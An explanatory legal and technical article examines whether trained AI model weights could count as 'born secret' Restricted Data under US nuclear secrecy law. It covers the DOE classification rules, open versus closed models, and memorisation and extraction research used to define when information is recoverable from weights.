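# Can a trained AI model's weights be classified as Restricted Data when nuclear information is recoverable from them?

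## Nuclear secrecy law and model weights

Restricted Data is a category in United States law for information about nuclear weapons, about producing the materials that go into them, and about using those materials to make energy. Congress created it in 1946. Information that fits the definition counts as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Officials and lawyers therefore often call it "born secret" or "born classified".

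This old rule may now apply to AI models. Training leaves a model with a good deal of scientific knowledge, stored in a large file of numbers called its weights. In October 2025 Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, suggested that this file might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear weapons information from it. Alternatively, the file might remain an ordinary commercial product, and only some of the text the model writes would be secret. The distinction matters most to companies that publish their weights for anyone to download, because if the file is secret, publishing it could break the law before anyone has used the model.

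### Ordinary classification and Restricted Data

Most American government secrets start as unclassified information. They become classified only when an official with the right authority decides that they fall within what a presidential executive order allows officials to classify. For example, a diplomat's notes on a new negotiation stay unclassified, however sensitive they are, until such an official decides otherwise.

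According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Restricted Data departs from this in two ways. No official has to act to put information into the category, and the government does not have to own or control the information. A company or a student can originate Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act then limits whom they may tell. The Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, but a person who does so without a security clearance may therefore have no right to keep it.

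The definition is subsection (y) of the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions*, which lawyers cite as 42 U.S.C. 2014(y). It takes in "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- The "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". An atomic weapon here is a device that uses nuclear energy and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count if it is a separable part.
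- "The production of special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235.
- "The use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which brings in nuclear reactors.

Data drop out of the category once the government declassifies or removes them under a separate section, 42 U.S.C. 2162.

Some terms in the definition have their own definitions, which widen it. "Design" covers plans, drawings and blueprints, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. "Research and development" includes "theoretical analysis", so a calculation on paper can qualify. The definition does not depend on who produced the information, where it came from or whether it is likely to cause harm. Quist reads the Act as implying that atomic energy information from foreign countries is Restricted Data, which would matter for a foreign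 company's model.

Taken literally, the third subject would cover much of any textbook on power reactors, but declassification narrows the category. The U.S. Code requires a continuous review of Restricted Data to find what the government can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and officials have released a great deal over the decades. Outsiders have trouble telling what remains secret. Physicists in the late 1940s complained that they did not know which findings they could lawfully publish, and an AI developer with no cleared staff is in much the same position today.

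The statutory definition of Restricted Data uses the word "data", while the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a short official restatement of that definition, uses "information". The two words mean nearly the same thing for a page of text. The difference matters for model weights because they are a file of numbers that nobody can read directly, so it is much less obvious whether the file is the information or only carries it.

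### How information came to be born secret

Scientists began American nuclear secrecy before the statute existed. In February 1939, within weeks of the news that uranium atoms could be split, the physicist Leo Szilard started urging colleagues to withhold their results for fear that Germany would use them. The first attempts failed, but by 1940 American researchers were withholding papers without any government order. One of those papers showed that carbon, in a form such as graphite, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone significantly differently if they had seen the American figures.

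This is one of the best cases for controlling nuclear information from the moment of discovery. Academics held the result, and the official committee on uranium had shown no interest in restricting it, so a system that waited for an official to act would have left it unprotected.

After the war, Congress tried for narrower controls. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Senator McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. The drafters struggled to separate the two. Meanwhile, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave too little protection. The final Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, controlled nearly all atomic energy information and put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission,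 in charge of the controls.

The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act, but the doctrine follows from the Act's definition of Restricted Data. All information on the listed subjects is Restricted Data from the start, and the Commission's power was to remove information from that category when it judged that publication would not harm the country's defence and security. Quist points out that the Act does not even call Restricted Data "classified"; readers have to infer that from its provisions on declassification.

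The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept that structure but loosened the controls around it, because Congress wanted American industry to build power stations and friendly countries to share in civilian nuclear technology. The Act replaced the old test for release, which barred anything that would adversely affect security, with the milder test of "undue risk". It also let the government move information on the military use of weapons into an intermediate category, later named Formerly Restricted Data, which people with ordinary military clearances could see. The 1954 text was stricter in one respect, adding "design" to a definition that had mentioned only the manufacture and use of weapons. The Department of Energy inherited the Commission's control over this information in 1977.

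The government has seldom had to fight over privately produced information, mostly because people complied when it asked, so there is almost no case law on the doctrine. In March 1950 the Commission asked the magazine *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges at the Commission's request. According to Quist, the government has only once gone to court against a private party that refused. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, another magazine, over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when the same material appeared elsewhere.

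There is also some doubt about how automatically information becomes Restricted Data in practice. Under rules the Energy Department issued in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, which fits poorly with the idea that no decision is needed.

### Weights, outputs, and open and closed models

A language model converts text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has many billions of weights, and a printout of them would show pages of decimals such as 0.0173 and -0.2208.

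Training sets a model's weights. Software gives the model a passage with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts the weights very slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained model produces gibberish and a trained one produces "Paris", though nobody entered that fact as a rule. Anyone who searched the weights for it would find only decimals, and the fact appears when someone runs the model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts weights with source code on this ground: people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

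An output is whatever the model produces in response to a particular input, such as the word "Paris", a poem, a computer program or an answer to a physics question. The same weights can yield different outputs to the same question, because the software usually chooses each word somewhat randomly from several likely ones. A single file of weights can therefore produce an unlimited number of outputs, nearly all of which no one has ever requested. A rule that covers only outputs would not apply until the model writes something, while a rule that covers weights would apply as soon as training ends, or earlier.

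The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their models' weights private, according to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). They run these closed-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and users run the model on their own machines. Federal documents describe open-weight models as having "widely available model weights", as in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department.

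In July 2026, Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available to the public as a closed model, which customers use through an API. Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. Customers of the closed version see only what Meta's service sends back, and Meta can change or stop the service. Anyone who downloads an open version has the whole file and can alter it.

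### The question about weights

Kylie Zhang, a graduate student at Princeton University, and Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs there, published a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy on 2 October 2025. Princeton CITP (2025) announced it the next day. A longer version with more footnotes is on the *The AI Law & Public Policy* blog. Much of the post discusses whether federal nuclear law would override state AI laws such as SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and one paragraph discusses model weights.

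In that paragraph Zhang and Henderson, both academics, tentatively suggest that an open model "might" be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from its weights. If the developer can stop a model from communicating such information, only its outputs might be classified. They leave open whether the entire model would be secret or just the weights "attributable to the nuclear information". They ask the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for the problem. At the end, they also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

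No court has ruled on whether a model's weights can be Restricted Data, and no agency, including the Energy Department, is known to have done so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some models, without a new law or an official decision. Mark and Scher (2025) instead treat the Act as a precedent for a system of classifying AI research, which would need new authority from Congress.

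In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, announced a cloud computing environment for material at the level of "Secret/Restricted Data", set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA 2026). If a model's weights belonged in that category, every copy would need similar protection, and the engineers who handled them would need clearances. A closed developer could perhaps comply, at great expense. But Zhang and Henderson write of an open release that "you can't take it back", and nobody could impose those conditions on a file that strangers in many countries already have on their own disks.

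Events in June 2026 showed that the government's ability to restrict a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government later let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, a Russian trade press report. The government relied on export law, not the Atomic Energy Act.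 Still, the order took effect only because Anthropic was able to switch the models off. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in a July 2026 column that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models.

That leaves the period before release, when the federal government looks least closely at the models it could never recall. Vagle reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. Yet the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The Tech Policy Press article objects that a plan to publish a model's weights is no reason to test it less. As of mid-October 2026, the administration had not published the framework, so developers could not check its terms. *The Many Open Questions*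 (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not say for certain.

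## Classifying information and classifying what carries it

Restricted Data is a class of information, and a model's weights are a file that may contain it. The Energy Department's regulations have separate rules for determining which facts are secret and which documents, drives and recordings are secret because of the facts in them. The phrase "born secret weights" conflates the information with the file.

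### The definitions

The department's rulebook is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which lawyers cite as 10 CFR part 1045. Four of its definitions bear on weights:

- Information is "facts, data, or knowledge", as opposed to the medium that holds it.
- Matter is whatever holds or presents information. It includes paper documents, electronic copies "at rest or in transit", and any other representation of information or data, "regardless of physical form or characteristics".
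- Classified matter is "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information".
- A source document is an existing classified document whose secrets someone carries over into new matter, whether by copying, paraphrasing or generating them "in new form". It must already be portion-marked, which means that each paragraph or other separable part has its own classification label.

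When a secret measurement is typed on a page, the measurement is information and the page is matter. The measurement stays secret even if someone burns the page, or if an authorised official cuts the measurement out so that the rest of the page can be made public. The rulebook therefore gives "declassification" two meanings, one for information that no longer needs protection and one for matter that no longer contains or reveals classified information.

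The department issued these rules in December 2018, and they never mention AI models or weights. The four definitions were unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations as of 6 August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule meant to take effect without the usual second round of rulemaking, would have ended part 1045 on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after objections, but a companion proposal with the same goal could still lead to an expiry date, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If part 1045 lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data would still be law, but the department's definitions of "information" and "matter" would no longer be in force.

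A model on a disk consists of the disk, the weights, and the facts the model can state. The disk is plainly a medium and the facts are plainly information, but the weights are harder to place. The better reading seems to be that the weights are matter, and that only the information they hold can be born secret. The regulations distinguish information from whatever holds it, and their phrase about representations "regardless of physical form" fits the weights well. Someone could still argue that a list of numbers encoding a weapon design is itself "data concerning" the design, and so is Restricted Data directly.

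A thing meets the definition of classified matter as soon as it contains or reveals secret information, but someone has to determine whether it does. The regulations assign this to a trained reviewer who reads the document, but a reviewer cannot tell what information a file of weights contains by reading it.

### "Contains or reveals"

The definition of classified matter joins "contains" and "reveals" with "or", so either is enough, but the regulations define neither verb. In ordinary English, a sealed envelope contains the drawing inside it but does not reveal it to someone who sees only the outside. A delivery log might reveal a secret without stating it, if a careful reader can work it out from the entries. The regulations address this second situation elsewhere, presuming that information on reactor products is unclassified as long as it does not reveal classified production rates.

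"Reveals" is the easier verb to apply to a model, because someone can test it by asking the model questions and checking whether the answers include the secret. But the result depends on the person asking as well as on the weights. An expert with a month to spare might get an answer that a casual user never would.

"Contains" avoids that problem, because what a file contains should not depend on who holds it. The word also suits a rule that has to apply before anyone has used the model. But applying it requires a test for whether a fact is present in numbers nobody can read, and the regulations don't include one.

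### The argument in steps

Zhang and Henderson make their case for classified weights in a few sentences. Laid out as premises, it looks like this:

1. Certain nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.
2. Training has embedded some of that information in a model's weights.
3. The public can retrieve it from the weights.
4. Whatever yields such information to the public is itself classified.
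5. Therefore the weights are classified, from the moment training encoded the information in them.

They make an exception for a model that someone can prevent from communicating the secret, in which case only the outputs would count. They expect this exception to apply to closed models, which a developer can filter, but not to open ones, where filtering is extremely difficult.

The first premise is the born secret doctrine. It may affect more developers than one would expect, because a company can acquire Restricted Data without access to government files. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, published literature may contain information that is still classified, and an unauthorised leak does not automatically declassify anything. A company that trains a model on public internet text might therefore train it on Restricted Data without knowing. It could not easily check, because people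 with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether something in the open literature is classified, or even whether it is technically accurate.

Experiments could support or undermine the second and third premises, which are claims about particular models. Zhang and Henderson never state the fourth premise, but their conclusion does not follow without it. It also has the least direct support in the regulations. The regulatory test is whether a thing "contains or reveals" classified information, which is close to, but not the same as, whether it yields that information to the public.

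A document in a locked safe is classified because it contains a secret, even though it reveals nothing to the public. By the same logic, weights that contain Restricted Data would be classified matter on the developer's own servers, regardless of any filter placed on the model. The exception makes sense only if "reveals" is the right test for models, and Zhang and Henderson do not explain why it should be.

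### Four hard cases for the fourth premise

#### An encrypted file

Suppose someone encrypts a weapon design and posts the file without the key. The file contains the design in some sense, since the key is all anyone needs to recover it, but the file is useless without it. American agencies rely on this when they send secret messages over ordinary networks through approved encryption equipment. If the owner later posts the key too, the public can read the design.

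Under the fourth premise, the file counts as classified once the public can open it, which is a sensible result. An open-weight model is like the file with its key attached, because anyone who downloads the weights can also download software to run them.

But sometimes the secret is in the key. In an encryption method called the one-time pad, the key is as long as the message, and some key will turn any scrambled file into any message of the same length, including a weapon design. Nobody would conclude that every scrambled file contains a weapon design. Similarly, if a user has to type most of a secret into a question before the model completes it, the user supplied the secret. Under the fourth premise, the weights would still count as having yielded it.

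#### A library

A physics library might contain every fact needed to work out a nuclear secret, even if no single book reveals it. According to Zhang and Henderson, Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and combined publicly available information to write the 1979 article that the government sued *The Progressive* to stop. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the paper. In both cases the government acted against the person's synthesis but not against the public sources behind it.

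The regulations have two rules for combinations of unclassified facts, and neither makes a library secret automatically. The association rule covers two or more facts that make a classified statement when combined "in a specific way". Readers of a library have to do that combining themselves. The compilation rule covers a large number of pieces whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification. That might cover a collection assembled for bomb designers. Even then, an official must either find an entry in a classification guide (the department's written instructions on which facts are secret) or get a decision from the director of the department's Office of Classification.

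So a determined reader can work out a secret from a library without the library being classified, which counts against the fourth premise. How far the same reasoning applies to a model depends on whether the user or the model combines the facts. A model that supplies separate facts for a physicist to assemble is much like a library, but one that produces the finished synthesis in reply to a single question is closer to Morland's article, or perhaps to Morland himself, since he combined the facts.

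#### A physics simulation code

A general program for simulating fluids and heat could in principle produce results about a nuclear weapon if the user supplied a full description of the weapon. Those results might be Restricted Data, but it would be odd to classify the program itself, because it consists of standard equations and the regulations presume basic physics and mathematics to be unclassified.

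By contrast, a code with secret measurements built in contains Restricted Data even if nobody ever runs it. Its classification depends on what the programmers put in rather than on how much a skilled user could calculate with it. This also counts against the fourth premise, which would classify the general code as Restricted Data too.

Models can resemble either kind of program. Most of what a model needs to answer questions about nuclear physics is ordinary science with many other uses, but a secret figure that it can reproduce from its weights is much more like a built-in measurement.

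#### A scientist's memory

A retired weapons designer can disclose Restricted Data to anyone at any time. The law does not treat the designer's brain as classified matter, although a very literal reading of "anything in physical or electronic form" could include it. Instead, the law puts duties on the person and classifies what the person writes down, as happened with Phillips's paper.

The law's treatment of a scientist who knows secrets is probably the best analogy for Zhang and Henderson's exception, since it leaves the scientist's memory alone and controls what the scientist discloses. It works because a scientist can understand the duty and the government can punish a breach. It would carry over to a closed model only through the developer, who can be held responsible for what the service outputs. But weights, unlike a scientist's memory, can be copied onto thousands of laptops, and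 once strangers hold copies, no one can be held responsible in that way.

#### A narrower premise

The fourth premise is therefore too broad as written. Under a narrower version, a file is classified matter if people who lack a particular piece of Restricted Data could get it from the file by practical means, without supplying the important parts themselves or doing the main reasoning. This version gives sensible answers in all four cases.

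No regulation or court has adopted this revised version. It would exclude an encrypted file without its key, so "contains" would have a narrower meaning than it does in ordinary English. Whether something contains information would also depend on how much effort still counts as "practical". Zhang and Henderson ask the government for clear thresholds, and it would need to set one for effort here.

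### One secret output or a secret file

The choice between classifying outputs and classifying weights has large practical effects. Suppose a commercial model writes one paragraph that turns out to be Restricted Data.

| | If only the paragraph is classified | If the weights are classified |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The transcript and any logged copies have to go into a secure system, or someone has to destroy them. | The file needs a secure system, and so does every server that loads it. |
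| Clearances | Anyone who handles the transcript needs one. | Every engineer with access to the file needs one. |
| Marking | The page carries its level at top and bottom, a Restricted Data notice, and the name of the classifier. | The drive needs a label, and anyone who opens the file must also see a warning. |
| Copies | There are probably a few, and investigators can look for them. | They include backups, server copies and, for an open model, every download. |
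| Later versions | Reviewers look for text that repeats or paraphrases the paragraph. | Every fine-tuned or compressed version becomes suspect. |

Classifying only the paragraph a model produces is far less burdensome, but the same weights could produce the same secret for another user, and with an open model nobody would know. The regulations require a review of output from classified computer systems unless someone has already reviewed and marked it or has marked it as a working paper. (For the review procedure, the rule cites the definitions section, apparently by mistake.) The rule assumes that the system is in a secure facility with trained staff nearby, but a consumer chatbot has no such staff.

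Zhang and Henderson suggest a middle course, classifying only the weights attributable to the nuclear information. The regulations allow something similar for documents. A classifier can mark separate portions, such as paragraphs or sentences, and the rules encourage writers to put Restricted Data in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. This works when a person can "reasonably" separate the parts. In a model, the same weights may help produce both a cooking recipe and an answer about plutonium, and it is not obvious that anyone could separate the two cleanly. A classifier who relied on the compilation rule could not mark portions at all, because matter classified under that rule "is never portion marked".

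Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often to give it a particular style or skill. This produces a new file with slightly different numbers, which probably keeps most of what the old one held. The natural way to classify the new file would be derivative classification, in which a trained person classifies new matter because it carries information that is already classified. But the classifier may rely only on a classification guide, a classification bulletin or a portion-marked source document, and weights without portion marks do not qualify as a source document. The classifier therefore could not use a classified model as the basis for classifying its fine-tuned versions, and would need a guide or bulletin that covered the information in them.

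If a government classifier finds no suitable guidance, the classifier refers the question to the director of the Office of Classification. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the information, and 90 days from receiving the material to report a new decision. Until then, the holder must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data. This timetable is workable for a report, but strangers could publish many new versions of a popular open model in 90 days.

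One rule could matter even if nobody settles whether weights are classified. Before releasing matter that "potentially contains" Restricted Data to the public, anyone who "generates or possesses" it must ensure that the department reviews it. The regulations define "person" to include corporations, and they apply to anyone who generates such matter, with or without a government contract. Read literally, they say that a company with good reason to suspect its open-weight model contains Restricted Data should take it to the department before release. The penalty for skipping the review looks weak. Unless the failure causes information to be misclassified, the regulations' section on sanctions provides only for administrative ones, such as reprimand, suspension or termination, which mean little to a company with no clearance or contract to lose. Disclosing Restricted Data is more serious, and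 the notice that the regulations require on documents containing it warns of criminal as well as administrative sanctions.

Classified weights would also stay classified indefinitely, because Restricted Data, unlike many ordinary secrets, has no date on which it becomes public. An authorised official has to declassify it, which for matter such as a weights file means deciding that the file no longer contains or reveals the secret.

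### Models trained on classified files

The clearest case for classified weights is a model that a government laboratory trains on classified documents. Suppose a laboratory takes a commercial model and fine-tunes it on several thousand weapons reports, all marked Secret Restricted Data. The regulations already provide a procedure for the result, even though they never mention models:

1. The new file potentially contains Restricted Data, so the laboratory must protect it at the highest level that it might contain.
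2. Until a review, the laboratory treats the file as a working paper, with a date, a classification level and the label "Draft" or "Working Paper".
3. A trained classifier must review it before it leaves the group that made it, when the group files it permanently, or once the group has kept it for more than 180 days without changes.
4. The classifier compares its contents with a classification guide, or with the reports that went into it if they are portion-marked.

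Training fits the definition of a source document fairly well, since a model that has learned from a report may hold the report's contents "in new form". The fourth step is difficult because the classifier cannot read the weights, and the model may have kept very little from a report it saw once. But the first two steps apply to whatever *might* contain a secret, so nobody has to prove that the model kept anything, and the cautious course is to give the weights the classification level of the files used in training.

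The weights would therefore be classified largely because of their history. That supports the claim that weights can be classified matter, but it lends much less support to Zhang and Henderson's wider argument, which concerns models that private companies train on public text. Those companies have no marked source documents, so whoever classifies the model would have to judge it by what it contains or outputs.

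The Pentagon may soon create files of this kind. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the article's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves". The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests on unclassified data would come first.

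Most of that material would be classified under the president's executive order, and only some, if any, would be Restricted Data. Much the same reasoning about information and matter applies, but the plan raises a further difficulty because people with the same clearance are not all entitled to the same secrets. The models would be separate versions made for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, but many people within the military could still share one of them. An office can withhold a paper report from a particular reader, but a model's operators have no equally simple way to withhold what the model has learned from that report.

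Ownership could also be awkward. The Pentagon would keep its data, but the trained weights would combine government secrets with one of the company's most valuable trade secrets, and the company could not take them back to an ordinary office. The Pentagon might also find it harder to change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models and had already moved about 90% of it. A change like that is simpler when the supplier's weights have not been trained on the customer's files.

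### Models that only run on classified networks

Running a model on a classified network is a separate and much more common case. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies in May 2026 to put their models on its classified networks. According to The Decoder, until the March plan the government let models process classified data but did not allow them to be trained on it.

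When a model processes a document, software turns the text into an input and the model produces an answer. The conversation may well be classified matter, but it does not change the model's weights. Training does change the weights, so the resulting file is new matter, and someone has to review it.

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, agreed to use OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move the machine to a classified network that it would share with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By 28 August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3, a model built to work through problems in steps, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and its parent agency, NNSA (2025). The model runs on Venado's own chips, so a copy of the weights must be on the machine.

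OpenAI developed o3 as a commercial product, and nothing public suggests that it was trained on weapons files. On the reading above, moving a copy to Los Alamos would not make its weights Restricted Data. The rule on output from classified systems would still apply to anything staff copied off the machine. Two identical copies of o3 could therefore be treated very differently. OpenAI's copy would be a product, while the laboratory's copy could not leave without a check, because it had been on a classified system and something secret might leave with it. If the laboratory fine-tuned its copy on weapons reports, the two copies would also differ in content.

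The laboratories may soon have more capacity for that kind of work. The classified cloud that the nuclear security agency announced in June 2026 could hold both such reports and a model trained on them.

No agency is known to have published a statement on whether weights are classified when a model only runs on a classified network or when it has trained on classified files. Contracts might contain an answer. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including a contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but many of the documents are heavily redacted. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government, along with cleared safety and alignment researchers. Staff would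 need those clearances to work around classified data whether or not the weights themselves were classified.

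## When weights contain a piece of information

The Energy Department's rules give no test for whether a file of weights "contains" a fact. Computer scientists have been developing such tests because authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for copying their work, and the lawsuits depend partly on whether the models still contain the text. Most of the evidence therefore comes from novels and encyclopaedia articles, and only some of it applies to nuclear information.

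### How facts end up in the weights

When a model trains on a sentence giving the melting point of a metal, many of its weights shift by tiny amounts. The next batch of text, perhaps about football or tax law, shifts many of the same weights again. By the end of training, each weight reflects adjustments from an enormous number of unrelated passages, and any lasting trace of the sentence about the metal is a faint pattern across many weights. Researchers can sometimes identify which parts of a model matter most when it states a fact, but the file has no line that a classification reviewer could black out.

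The weights are also far too small to hold all the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 7 terabytes of text.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, to measure how much a model can memorise. They measured capacity with random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity,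 then began to learn general patterns in place of specific details.

The exact figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight in a similar test where models had to learn random labels. In both experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or a two-thousandth of its training text. But a nuclear secret might fill a page or less. A page of 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits of plain text, which would fit in about 4,400 weights, or about 20,000 at the lower estimate. So a model must have lost most of what it was trained on, but it could still contain a particular page.

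### Exact text, paraphrase and dormant knowledge

Researchers know most about verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a long passage word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print passages from its training data. Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in 2023, and the longest exact passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters. Researchers have since recovered whole books from models.

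A model can also convey a text's content without reciting it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the novel *A Game of Thrones* from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They scored the attempt at 0% because the output had no long run of words that matched the book. Yet the model wrote about the book's characters and events, including a tall, gaunt figure stepping out of the trees.

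That gap matters more for nuclear law than for copyright. The Atomic Energy Act restricts facts, principles and discoveries, which American copyright law does not protect. If a model stated a secret measurement in new words, there might be no copyright problem, but the measurement would still be Restricted Data. Tests for exact text therefore probably miss much of what a classification official would care about. They can also flag a long memorised passage that contains nothing secret.

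Some information in a model's weights can be extracted only after further training. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on Haruki Murakami's novels and could then extract long passages by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book, with single stretches of more than 460 words. Murakami's novels could not have supplied all that text, so it must have been in the weights before the fine-tuning.

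This fits with the evidence summarised in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. It also means that a reviewer who only asks a model questions could miss a secret that a little further training would bring out. But further training can also add knowledge. If a reviewer fine-tuned a model on physics papers and it then output a secret, the reviewer would have to show that the secret did not come from the papers.

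### Defining "recoverable"

A piece of information is recoverable from a set of weights if a stated method produces it with a stated probability, within a stated number of tries or amount of time or money. The method includes the prompt, the software settings, any further training and whatever the user already knows. This definition also requires a rule for what counts as a match, such as identical wording or a number correct to two digits.

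Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) put most of this into mathematical form in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The usual test at the time split a training passage in two, gave the model the first part, and checked whether its single "greedy" answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token, matched the second. But real users can ask the same thing many times and get different answers, so Hayes and colleagues worked out how many tries a user would need to get the passage at least once.

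Suppose each try produces the passage with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, a thousand tries all fail with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of success is about 63%. To find how many tries give a chosen chance of success P, rearrange the formula:

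n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

For a 99% chance at p = 0.001, the answer is about 4,600 tries.

| Chance per try | Chance of success within 1,000 tries | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.99% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | About 693,000 | About 4.6 million |

A 0.1% chance is very high for a long passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the whole passage has only about a 0.5% chance. For the passage to reach 0.1%, its tokens need to average about 87%, which rarely happens unless the model has memorised the text.

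A tester with the weights can find p without running the model thousands of times, by feeding in the known passage once, reading off the probability of each token, and multiplying these probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the predicted and actual results agreed.

For nuclear information, the shortcut requires the tester to already know the secret. Anyone can buy a novel to test against, but a company without cleared staff cannot calculate how likely its model is to output a fact that the company does not know. Only someone with access to Restricted Data could run the test properly, and the results would be unlikely to become public.

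The formula also gives only the chance that the secret appears somewhere among the outputs, and the user still has to recognise it. Hayes and colleagues note that a thief can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, but a figure from a weapon design is much harder to check. If the right value came up in 40 of 100 answers and no wrong value came up more than five times, almost anyone could pick it out. If it came up once in 1,000 answers, among hundreds of different wrong values, the user could do little more than guess. A definition for classification purposes should therefore count a secret as recovered only when the method also identifies which value is correct.

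### Results from books

In the largest of these studies on open-weight models, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

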